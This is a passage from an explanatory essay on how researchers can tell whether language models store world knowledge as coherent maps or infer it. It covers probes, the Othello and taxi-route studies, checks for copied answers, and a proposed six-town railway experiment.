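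A useful control is therefore to run the same probe on a hand-built list of the training facts. If the probe can recover the distances from that list too, its success on the network doesn't show that training stored them. Researchers should also run the probe on an untrained network and test it on railways left out of the probe's own training.

One six-town railway is too small for a reliable test. There are 360 possible orders, so if someone tries 100 random directions and each gives a random order, the chance that at least one is right is about 24%. A direction that gives the right order for every one of hundreds of railways is very unlikely to do so by chance.

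### Do the answers fit together?

A network with a single map should give consistent distances. On a line, if B and D are two stops apart and D and E are one stop apart, then B and E must be either one or three stops apart. Copied answers, shortcuts and separately stored consequences need not obey such constraints. On-demand inference from correct facts would obey them, so consistent distances can reveal a shared structure but not whether the network worked out its answers during training or when queried.

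Much of this research began with the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to read the board from a network's activations, then changed the activations to represent a different board. The network's predicted moves mostly became legal for the new board, which was good evidence that the network used the representation.

In 2024 Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed that a model can make accurate predictions without having a coherent map. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York, and the turns the models predicted were nearly always legal. The researchers then tested whether the models accepted the same continuations after two routes that ended at the same intersection, and whether they distinguished between routes that ended at different ones. The models often failed these tests. The street maps that the researchers reconstructed from the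 models' outputs contained impossible roads, and the models performed poorly on detours.

On the railway, the journeys A to B to C and E to D to C both end at C. A network that allows D as the next stop after only one of them does not represent the passenger's location coherently, even if it rarely makes mistakes on ordinary journeys.

The orbit predictors that produced a different law of gravity for each slice of data show a similar problem. In that 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested what a network reuses when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have learned the forces easily. The same approach applied to Othello suggests that networks tend to confuse boards that allow the same next moves.

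One possible explanation for these failures is that next-token training puts less pressure on a network to represent details that don't affect the next token, as Rofin and colleagues found for some Othello squares. A network can therefore have a real representation of the board that is uneven and incomplete.

The taxi model trained on random walks did much better on the coherence tests than models trained on efficient routes, which cover only a narrow selection of the ways to cross the city.

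Another objection to the orbit experiment is that predicting a planet's path doesn't require forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network might have learned something about the shapes of orbits instead. Finetuning it on forces could then fail even if its representation of the orbits was coherent. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that the network had found Newton's law, but not against every kind of stored structure. To test for ellipses, researchers could change how the network represents one feature of an orbit, such as its width, and check whether all the later positions it predicts change to match.

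### Ruling out copied answers

The most obvious way to rule out copying is to search the training text for the answer. This is possible only when developers publish the text, and a search can miss paraphrases, translations, tables and documents that merely mention a person and the right answer together.

Invented facts solve much of this problem, because nobody wrote about them before the experiment. But researchers still have to check the training text they generate for answers to the test questions. CaKE, an editing method that Shi tested, trains on practice questions about each new fact. Its apparent gains in multi-hop reasoning all came from questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. On the other questions, it did no better than ordinary finetuning.

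A model may be able to guess answers about invented facts from word frequencies. If half the invented people live in Tokyo, "Japanese" will be a good guess for any of them. Researchers can mention every answer equally often and check how often the model gives each one to unrelated questions. If the facts describe tracks between neighbouring towns on a railway line, each end town appears in one fact and every other town in two, so researchers need to add sentences about the end towns to make the counts equal. The number of different neighbours would still reveal which towns are at the ends, so the best questions compare two towns from the middle.

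### An experiment with six towns

All of these tests could be combined in a single experiment on many six-town railways, which would go as follows:

1. Researchers invent 1,000 railways with made-up town names in random order. The training text gives every track in both directions and a landmark for each town, and mentions all towns equally often.
2. For 400 railways, the text includes practice questions about distances and landmarks, so that the network learns what such questions mean. For another 100, it states the answers to the test questions a known number of times, to measure how much copying helps.
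3. The other 500 railways have only tracks and landmarks. The researchers ask which of D and E is nearer to A. The correct answer is D, which is three stops away, while E is four. Guessing would be right half the time, give or take about 4.5 percentage points.
4. They change two tracks on 250 of these railways. C now connects to E instead of D, and F connects to D instead of E. The new order is A, B, C, E, D, F, so E is now nearer to A. They stop training once the network can name the new neighbours, and use the unchanged railways to check for damage.

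D and E each have two neighbours before and after the change, so counting neighbours can't give the answer. The one remaining shortcut is to notice which of the two is next to the far end of the line. That town is E before the change and D afterwards, so a network using this shortcut would update its answer just as one using on-demand inference would.

Two interventions on the original network can distinguish these cases. In the first, the researchers replace the network's activations for C, which the question doesn't mention, with those for F while the network answers the question. A network that steps outwards from A would then continue from F and reach E first. In the second, they move D's embedding past E's along the direction that seems to encode position.

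| Account | Original answer | After the tracks change | With F in place of C | With D moved past E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored consequence | D | D | D | E |
| On-demand inference | D | E | E | D |
| Copied from the corpus | D, if the text states it | D | D | D |
| Shortcut (next to the far end) | D | E | D | D |

If the network's map shifts as it learns the new tracks, a stored consequence could also change to E in the third column, but the last two columns would still identify it. If the network works back from D and E towards A, replacing C might make it guess instead of answering E, but this would still show that it needed C.

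The researchers also need to check that the edit lets the network use the new track. They can ask which landmark a passenger travelling from B through C reaches next. The answer should change from D's landmark to E's. If it does, but the network still answers that D is nearer to A, the network can use the new track and has probably kept an old stored distance. If neither answer changes, the edit may not have changed enough in the network to show whether the distance was stored. As in the experiment with images and rewards, the evidence comes from comparing two questions that depend on the same change.

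A network may store the answers for some railways and infer them for others. An average would hide this mixture, so the researchers should count how many railways show each pattern.
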